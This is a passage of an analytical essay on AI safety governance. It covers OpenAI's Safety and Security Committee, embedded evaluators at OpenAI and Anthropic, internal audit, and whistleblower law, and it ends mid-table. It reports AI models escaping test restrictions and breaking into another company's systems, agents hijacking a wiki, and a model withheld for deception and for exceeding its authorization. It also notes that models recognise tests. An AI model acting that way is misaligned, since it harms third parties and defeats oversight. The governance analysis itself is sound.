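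## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a power to halt releases, with and without its supports

Following one AI developer's levers through particular decisions is more practical than counting accidents, which would take decades. OpenAI is a good subject because a lawsuit and an agreement with two states have put some of its arrangements on record. In 2023 it promised a safety team a large budget. Later it gave a board committee a veto and some of the other levers that are supposed to make a veto work.

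### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. On paper, the team had a protected budget, because OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving its promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders have no records of computing use to check these accounts against.

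The wording left plenty of room for a shortfall. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team could expect 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. Once the company was using 500 units a year, those 5 would be 1 percent of the total. OpenAI could also have left most of the allocation to the last year while insisting it would keep its word. The team had little recourse beyond the managers who were refusing it, especially after Sutskever lost his board seat in the November 2023 crisis.

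Those who favor combining safety levers can say that the budget needed someone with the authority to enforce it. But a better-drafted budget might have been enough. If OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing time each month and published the figures, any shortfall would have been obvious within weeks, although managers could still have chosen to accept the embarrassment.

### What the agreement with California provides

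According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became an independent committee of the board in September 2024, with the power to delay launches over safety concerns, and company leaders were to brief it on safety evaluations of major models. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

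A year later, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the levers people usually want around a veto. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

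| Lever | What the California agreement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release | Whether it can stop training or internal testing |
| Approval right | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Which actions count |
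| Information right | The SSC's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the safety information its directors receive | Whatever managers don't send to the directors |
| Duty to the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | How to judge what the mission requires |
| Staff and services | The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much goes to the SSC |
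| Separate directors | The SSC's chair and, within a year, at least one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | Whether the second one joins the SSC |

The SSC can halt a release without showing that the model has crossed a risk threshold. This power could matter a great deal when a danger is as unclear as the danger from foam was at NASA. But the SSC still needs some reason for suspicion, which depends on the information that reaches it.

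The chair's information right covers only what the company's directors receive. If managers tell those directors about 30 percent of alarming test results, the chair learns about the same 30 percent. The other three members named in 2024 already sit on the company's board, so the right mainly prevents one lever (the chair's independence from that board) from weakening another (the chair's access to information). The agreement gives no such right to the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, although the company or the chair may share the same material voluntarily.

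The duty to consider only the mission applies to the company's directors as well as to the SSC. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, called it a critical requirement in November 2025. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) quotes the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission doesn't explicitly mention it. That worry may be overstated, since a catastrophe wouldn't benefit humanity. A more serious difficulty is that the duty lets directors approve a risky release if they sincerely believe humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, even though it bars them from approving one to please shareholders.

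The clause on staff and services gives the nonprofit's board the final say if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit needs. But almost all of that board's members are also directors of the company, so they would be deciding a claim against a business they help to run. The agreement also doesn't set aside a fixed budget for the SSC.

The agreement doesn't protect the SSC's members from removal either. They have no fixed terms, and nothing in the agreement stops the nonprofit's board, on which chief executive Sam Altman sits, from replacing them. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority but doesn't need permission. Replacing a stubborn member with a compliant one might not even count as such a change. The state does have a contract that OpenAI cannot end without the state's written consent, and a court in San Francisco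 would hear any disputes.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified about the SSC's record in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

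In this testimony, the delays caused by requests for data suggest that the SSC used its veto to get information, as Aghion and Tirole's model allows, although it had to know what to ask for.

The two formal requests are harder to interpret. Kolter didn't say publicly which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what had worried the SSC. They may have come before the California agreement, so they aren't evidence of what its clauses added. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the SSC's authority, or that the delays were short and caused little disruption, so nobody had much reason to object.

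The two requests in Kolter's testimony are consistent with either success or failure by the SSC. Suppose it reviewed 20 releases. Two requests would be a sign of success if managers expected a thorough review and prepared the other 18 releases properly. But if ten releases were dangerous and the SSC noticed only the two most obvious cases, it missed eight.

### Who does the checking?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so their ability to question the company depends heavily on their staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. The hires it had announced were for grants and general operations. OpenAI said in March that it expected to spend at least $1 billion on grants and programs over the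 next year. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Company employees may still do a lot of work for the SSC, but the agreement under which the company supplies staff and services isn't public. If managers decide those employees' pay and promotion, the employees are in a similar position to NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident, whose jobs depended on the programs they checked.

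OpenAI also has to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to include figures for the SSC's funding, staff and access to technology. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. None appears to have been published by early December, so there is still no official account of the SSC's resources. The agreement's clause on annual reports doesn't mention the SSC, so OpenAI wouldn't have to include such an account in the report.

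The teams that test OpenAI's models have changed as well. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's findings were supposed to reach the company's leaders and board under the arrangements Caputo described in 2024. OpenAI denied the report on August 18, saying that it still had the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides seem to agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle particular risks.

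For the SSC, whether someone still combines the safety findings matters more than what the team is called. Specialists who work beside the engineers may detect problems earlier, as TNW acknowledges. But if no one combines their results, the SSC could receive three separate reassurances about a model whose abilities are dangerous only in combination. A single head of safety could prevent that, but the SSC would then get its information mainly from a manager at the company it oversees.

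On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. As a prominent AI alignment researcher, he needs less help to understand test results. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

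About six weeks before the deadline, Christiano's appointment also met the agreement's requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The appointment probably changes the SSC more, because an expert who expects trouble can ask for tests that four busy directors might not think of. But if the SSC really has no staff, that expert will still have to get the answers from the company.

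### Models that nobody planned to release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their restrictions and broken into another company's systems. A veto over releases could not have stopped the break-in because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research and not intended for release.

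It is unclear whether the SSC had any other authority over these tests. The agreement gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development would naturally include testing. The SSC can also require "mitigation measures", which could include isolating a model or pausing an experiment. But the only specific measure the agreement mentions is halting the release of models or systems. The contract that defines the SSC's approval right might clarify this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

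A wider remit wouldn't have helped if the SSC didn't know what was happening. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize the significance of that activity, and testing then resumed. Leaders cannot brief a committee on something they haven't understood. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had heard about earlier failures to contain models, or whether it played any part before the incident. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation afterward.

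Widening the SSC's remit can help more when the committee is also more effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 dangerous decisions concern releases and 40 concern internal testing. A committee that reviews only releases, and stops half of the dangerous ones, prevents 30. With enough staff to stop every dangerous release, it would prevent 60. If it instead kept its old success rate but also reviewed internal testing, it would prevent 50. With both improvements it would prevent all 100. The improvements add 30 and 20 separately but 70 together, an interaction of 20, so they are complements.

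After the incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. By September, a new model had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it. That evaluation works as a veto over internal use, a stage the SSC's agreement doesn't clearly cover. It is not publicly known whether the SSC ordered or approved any of these steps.

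OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It was the first model to reach the critical level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's safety framework, so its release should have been a major decision for the SSC. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections and better alignment than in the previous model, but also says that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The overview doesn't mention the SSC. The committee may have examined the model closely and approved it, but the public can't tell what the committee asked for or whether it had doubts.

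### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The company gave up something valuable by cancelling the release, since it had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

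The public accounts don't credit the SSC with the decision, which came 19 days after Christiano joined the committee. They attribute it to OpenAI as a whole, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says only that the company "has chosen not to release" the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, a manager who was not a member of the SSC, explained the decision. That is weak evidence that managers made it, since a company might well choose the same person to speak to reporters about a committee's decision.

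If the SSC ordered the company to withhold the model, this is the clearest known use of its veto. If managers withheld it because they expected the SSC to refuse, the veto worked without being used, as British shareholders' votes on takeovers seem to have done. If managers would have withheld it anyway, the SSC made no difference in this case, and the reason was their own caution or fear of another public incident. OpenAI was under other strong pressures that autumn, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and California was investigating the July incident.

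These explanations would be easier to tell apart if OpenAI published when managers first proposed withholding the model and whether the SSC had reviewed it by then. Documents showing that OpenAI planned a launch before the review and canceled it afterward would point toward the SSC.

### What each view can take from the record

The SSC obtained delays, and apparently useful data, with no publicly known staff of its own. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that a veto adds nothing without staff. But the SSC had access to information as well as a veto. Company leaders were supposed to brief it from September 2024 onward, and three of its first four members were already directors with access to the company board's information. Its record therefore can't show what a completely uninformed committee would have done, and no comparable company had the same information without the veto.

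Advocates of adopting safety levers in sets can point out that the SSC visibly acted before releases, when information reached it routinely. Nothing public shows it acting on the internal tests that went wrong, where warnings had not reached the right leaders. This pattern would appear if the SSC had no right to information about those tests, but also if its remit excluded internal testing. In the second case, more staff would help much less, because they would be looking into decisions that the SSC couldn't change. The 2023 promise of computing power fits the case for sets better, because the team that was promised it apparently had a claim to resources but no way to enforce it.

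The view that control of the company decides everything has barely been tested. Kolter reported no pushback, and no public account describes the SSC insisting on a delay that the company's leaders strongly opposed. The agreement gives the SSC some protection that the Superalignment team lacked, because the state can take OpenAI to court. But the nonprofit's board can change the SSC's membership, and it is unclear how a public share sale would affect the SSC's contractual rights. The Economic Security Project publicized a coalition's May 2026 request that California examine whether the structure provided any independent oversight.

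California's willingness to enforce its agreements may therefore matter as much as their wording. In November it sued both the nonprofit and the company over the July incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight, then refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, even a state with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened, which makes it harder to assume that part-time directors could find out by asking.

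Several documents would clear up much of this. The nonprofit board's decision of September 2024 defines the SSC's authority, the contract with the company defines its approval right, and the services agreement should show what help it can demand. OpenAI was supposed to give the attorney general the contract, so the state may already know whether internal testing falls within the SSC's remit. The SSC's minutes would show what it heard before July and what it decided about GPT-6.1 Astra. The embedded assessors described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may add independent evidence about the models, but that evidence would not cover the SSC's own conduct. The public knows about the two formal delays largely because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify, and the state's lawsuit could bring out more in the same way.

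## Information without authority at AI developers: embedded evaluators, internal audit and staff who raise concerns

Outside evaluators, internal auditors and worried employees may learn that a model is dangerous, but none of them can stop a company from using or releasing it. They have to persuade someone who can, such as a manager, a regulator or a board committee with a veto. In the invented example of the veto and the information right, information alone stopped 10 percent of dangerous releases because managers sometimes listened. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to show outsiders much more than before. The terms of those agreements largely determine who can act on what the outsiders find.

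### Anthropic and METR

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company, using its tools and records. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

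On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

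METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and explain which conclusions depended on it. However, readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

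METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less certain. That version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company's overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

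An evaluator can also get a company to correct its work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. But revising a report is a small concession, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would delay a valuable release on METR's advice.

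Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company's employees, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the most serious. METR has some protection, since Anthropic would embarrass itself by ending the arrangement just after an unwelcome finding, but that may not be enough if the finding threatened a very valuable model.

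### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." The four agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower than that. The table summarizes them, using the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and those the research nonprofit Transluce published itself.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who sets the scope | What it can publish |
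|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | The agreement lists four claims to test | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Chiefly the needs of OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |
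| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | The agreement fixes the run, and METR sets priorities within it | Its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | OpenAI decides on any extra access | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

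Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although it includes at least one internal-only model and the unedited reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

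Apollo's embedded evaluators have limited access to OpenAI employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if Apollo is approached by someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These employees therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships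 over time.

Control over an evaluation's scope can matter as much as the depth of access. Suppose a company has ten training runs, two of which hide a serious problem. Evaluators who choose three runs at random have a 53 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the company chooses, and knows where the problems are, the chance may be zero. OpenAI's choice of run for METR is easier to defend than most, because the largest run is an obvious place to look, but outsiders can't tell what METR would have chosen if it had seen every run.

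The Transluce agreement partly makes up for these limits by giving the SSC, which can halt a release, Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction to the SSC directly if OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve them. The SSC can therefore see results on internal-only models that the public won't. METR sees more at Anthropic, and the directors can read whatever it publishes, but they don't have to decide anything in response. Anthropic has strengthened detection, while OpenAI has strengthened the link between findings and decisions, and either company could copy the other.

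Evaluators might lose some of their access if they had a veto. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers volunteer more information to an adviser than to someone who can overrule them. Managers may also be guarded with evaluators who can publish, but developers are probably more willing to invite in evaluators who can only publish than evaluators who can stop a launch.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors normally report to the board or its audit committee, which approves their work plan and has a say in appointing and dismissing their chief. They can demand records from any department, but they don't run the controls they examine and cannot block a product. The directors decide what to do about the auditors' findings.

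The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that frontier developers need an internal audit function. It could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that it creates friction and that senior managers can capture it. At an AI developer, auditors would need enough technical skill to recognize a badly designed test, and access to training and internal use as well as releases. Developers would also need to consider how they pay auditors. Anthropic expects its outside evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and internal auditors paid partly in shares would not meet that standard.

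Auditors also need standards to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned to pass the test during training. Under these conditions, internal auditors could not certify that a model is safe, but they could check simpler matters, such as whether the safety team saw the final version of a model or whether a survey's results were added up correctly. They also have one set of written rules to audit against, the developer's own published safety framework. Kodama and Chen explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework.

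Outside audits have fallen well short of this kind of access. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too little because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures rather than on the model, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Testing a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. They proposed four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period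 to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

The pilots at OpenAI take place early in model development, but they last only weeks or months and cover only selected questions. An internal audit team could follow up every year and tell outside evaluators where to look. It could not publish its findings, so its warnings would have an effect only if directors were willing to act on them.

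### What SB 53 protects

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees in the state whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risk. According to Kodama and Chen, a developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague on the risk staff with authority to investigate. The protection applies even if the employee is mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

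Other employees in California rely on an older, broader law, which protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a legal violation. This would include a false public statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's safety framework. An engineer outside the risk team who reports a danger that involves no legal violation has weaker protection.

Neither law covers disclosures to the press or to private organizations, according to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Embedded evaluators are private organizations, so an employee who tells one about a danger seems to depend on the company's permission rather than on legal protection.

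Companies also have their own rules. OpenAI has had a line for anonymous reports since April 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation, recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies, and requires managers to pass concerns on promptly. Like SB 53, these rules are mainly about reporting concerns, but much safety work consists of ordinary conversations with outside experts.

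### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the policies "clear" and the matter a "breach of trust". The three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, which OpenAI had not named as of October 5. Nolan notes that Bloomberg linked at least some of the information to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

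In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, Balesni had checked with managers, understood that senior leaders supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

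Wang's case concerned email access rather than outside contact. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove the access, but it failed to do so. According to the letter, Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether the researchers broke them, and the public record doesn't settle either point. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Bullock withheld judgment on the dismissals but thought the law did not protect disclosures of this kind and probably should not. A company has good reason to protect technical secrets, which can also be dangerous if the wrong people obtain them. The researchers described most of what they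 did as normal collaboration, not whistleblowing.

### Clear rules and secure jobs

Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. Vague rules deter useful outside contact as well as leaks. Suppose an employee values raising a concern with an outside evaluator at 10 units and would lose 100 by being dismissed. If the rules clearly allow the conversation, the employee speaks up. If vague rules create a 20 percent chance of dismissal for any outside contact, the expected loss is 20, so the employee stays silent, even if managers would have welcomed the conversation.

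More job security can make up for vague rules. If a first mistake brought only a warning, which the employee counted as a loss of 30, the expected loss would fall to 6 and the employee would speak. But clear rules cannot fully replace job security, because managers may not follow them. If managers found excuses to dismiss a fifth of the employees who had permitted conversations, the employee would again stay silent. Staff at Boeing had similar concerns about retaliation even after the company changed their reporting lines.

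Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The agreements with the four assessors partly do this, since an approved employee presumably knows that talking to an assessor is allowed. They do much less for employees who haven't been approved. OpenAI could let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about safety, while still forbidding them to hand over code or technical designs. It would lose some control over its secrets but gain warnings that managers might not have passed on.

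### Can publicity stand in for authority?

People who think information is enough expect outsiders to supply the missing authority. Customers can leave, investors can sell, regulators can sue and legislators can pass new laws. Managers who expect such a response may behave better beforehand. This works only if outsiders understand the finding, have some power over the company, and act before the harm is done.

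Publicity has already changed companies' policies. Altman pledged access for evaluators after details of the Hugging Face break-in had shaken the field. NPR reported that METR's November findings on the speed of Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. But public attention also fades. Two months after the pledge, OpenAI announced pilots that were narrower than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement cited a White House accord instead of Altman's pledge, but he still welcomed the pilots, which OpenAI had accepted voluntarily.

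Publicity is much less suited to stopping a particular release. Suppose an evaluation takes six weeks, redactions and fixes take two more, and outsiders need 60 days to respond effectively. After those 116 days, a company that launches a model every two months would have released the next one and be days away from releasing the one after. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it gives outsiders less time to respond.

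The official response to the Hugging Face break-in was slower still. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, California issued an investigative subpoena around the beginning of October, and the state sued in mid-November, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The public may also learn about incidents late. According to Nolan, OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site but did not disclose this until independent researchers did. Nolan also reports that the company has conceded it needs clearer disclosure standards.

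Mandatory reporting can shorten the first delay. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, allows 72 hours. However, these deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so they do little about a dangerous model that has not yet caused one.

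Redaction makes a finding harder for outsiders to judge, even when it arrives in time. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because researchers can't develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because publishing it might speed up other developers, which would create a danger of its own. Transluce will give the SSC unredacted findings, which avoids this conflict because the secrets go to a few directors rather than the public. If similar reports reached the committee before its final review of each model, it could halt a release without waiting for customers, courts or legislators to react.

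## What interactions do to a ranking of levers, and to the choice of the next reform

People who want AI developers to be more careful can usually win only a few reforms at a time, so they ask which safety lever matters most. Investors and regulators who want a single score for how well a company manages its risks are asking a similar question. Both questions are hard to answer because levers interact. The value of adding one depends on which others are already in place.

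### One lever, several ranks

Suppose a safety committee could have a veto, an information right and a protected budget for its own staff. The table gives an invented value for each combination. The figures for the veto and the information right are the same as in the earlier two-lever example.

| Levers in place | Dangerous releases stopped (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Veto | 2 |
| Information right | 10 |
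| Protected budget | 8 |
| Veto and information right | 40 |
| Veto and budget | 15 |
| Information right and budget | 20 |
| All three | 80 |

Subtracting one row from another shows what each lever adds from each starting point.

| Already in place | Veto adds | Information right adds | Budget adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Veto | – | 38 | 13 |
| Information right | 30 | – | 10 |
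| Budget | 7 | 12 | – |
| Both of the others | 60 | 65 | 40 |

When each lever is adopted alone, the information right adds the most, the budget comes second and the veto is a distant third. Once the committee has the information right, the veto adds three times as much as the budget. Added after the other two, the veto is worth 60 points, thirty times its value alone. An adviser would therefore be correct to rank the veto below the budget for a company with no levers, but above it for a company that already has the information right.

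Some comparisons between levers don't depend on which ones a company already has. The information right adds more than the veto or the budget from every starting point where the company could choose between them. If all three cost the same, someone who didn't know the company's existing levers could still recommend starting with the information right.

The figures also can't serve as shares of the total, because they don't add up to the 80 percent that the levers stop together. The levers' effects add up to 20 points if each is measured alone, and to 165 points if each is measured as the last one added.

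### The Shapley value

One way to divide the 80 points is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It is the average of what a lever adds over every order in which a company could adopt the levers. With n levers, the Shapley value of lever i is

(1/n!) × Σ [v(the levers before i, plus i) − v(the levers before i)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Three levers have six orders.

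| Order of adoption | Veto adds | Information right adds | Budget adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, information right, budget | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Veto, budget, information right | 2 | 65 | 13 |
| Information right, veto, budget | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Information right, budget, veto | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Budget, veto, information right | 7 | 65 | 8 |
| Budget, information right, veto | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| Average | 26.8 | 33.3 | 19.8 |

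The averages add up to 80, apart from rounding, so the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide the credit, or the bill, for a full set of levers that a company already has.

A lever's Shapley value, its average gain across all orders of adoption, is a poor guide to the next reform. The veto's is 26.8 points, but a company that adopts only the veto gains 2. Three levers that never interacted and always added 26.8, 33.3 and 19.8 points would have the same Shapley values, yet adopting only the veto would then gain 26.8 points. The average also gives equal weight to every order, including those nobody would follow. It also depends on which levers are under consideration. If managers will never grant a protected budget, the veto's Shapley value falls to 16 and the information right's to 24.

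A one-by-one ranking is still sound when interactions are small compared with the differences between levers. Suppose three levers add 30, 20 and 10 points alone, and having one changes the value of another by at most 4 points. With one other lever in place, the first is worth at least 26 points, the second between 16 and 24, and the third at most 14, so the order never changes.

A ranking also works for companies that share a starting point. If every AI developer already gave its safety committee full access to test results, "veto before budget" would be good advice for all of them, though it would become bad advice for any developer that withdrew that access.

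### What happens when a scorecard adds up levers

Most scorecards add up items or average them. Suppose one company scores 90 for its veto, 90 for its information right and 0 for its budget, while another scores 55 for each. The first company has the higher average, 60 against 55, because its two strong levers make up for the missing one. Both methods treat an extra point on any lever as worth the same whatever the scores on the others, which assumes that the levers don't interact.

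The alternatives make different assumptions.

| Method | What it implies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Each lever adds the same amount whatever else is in place | A high score makes up for a missing lever |
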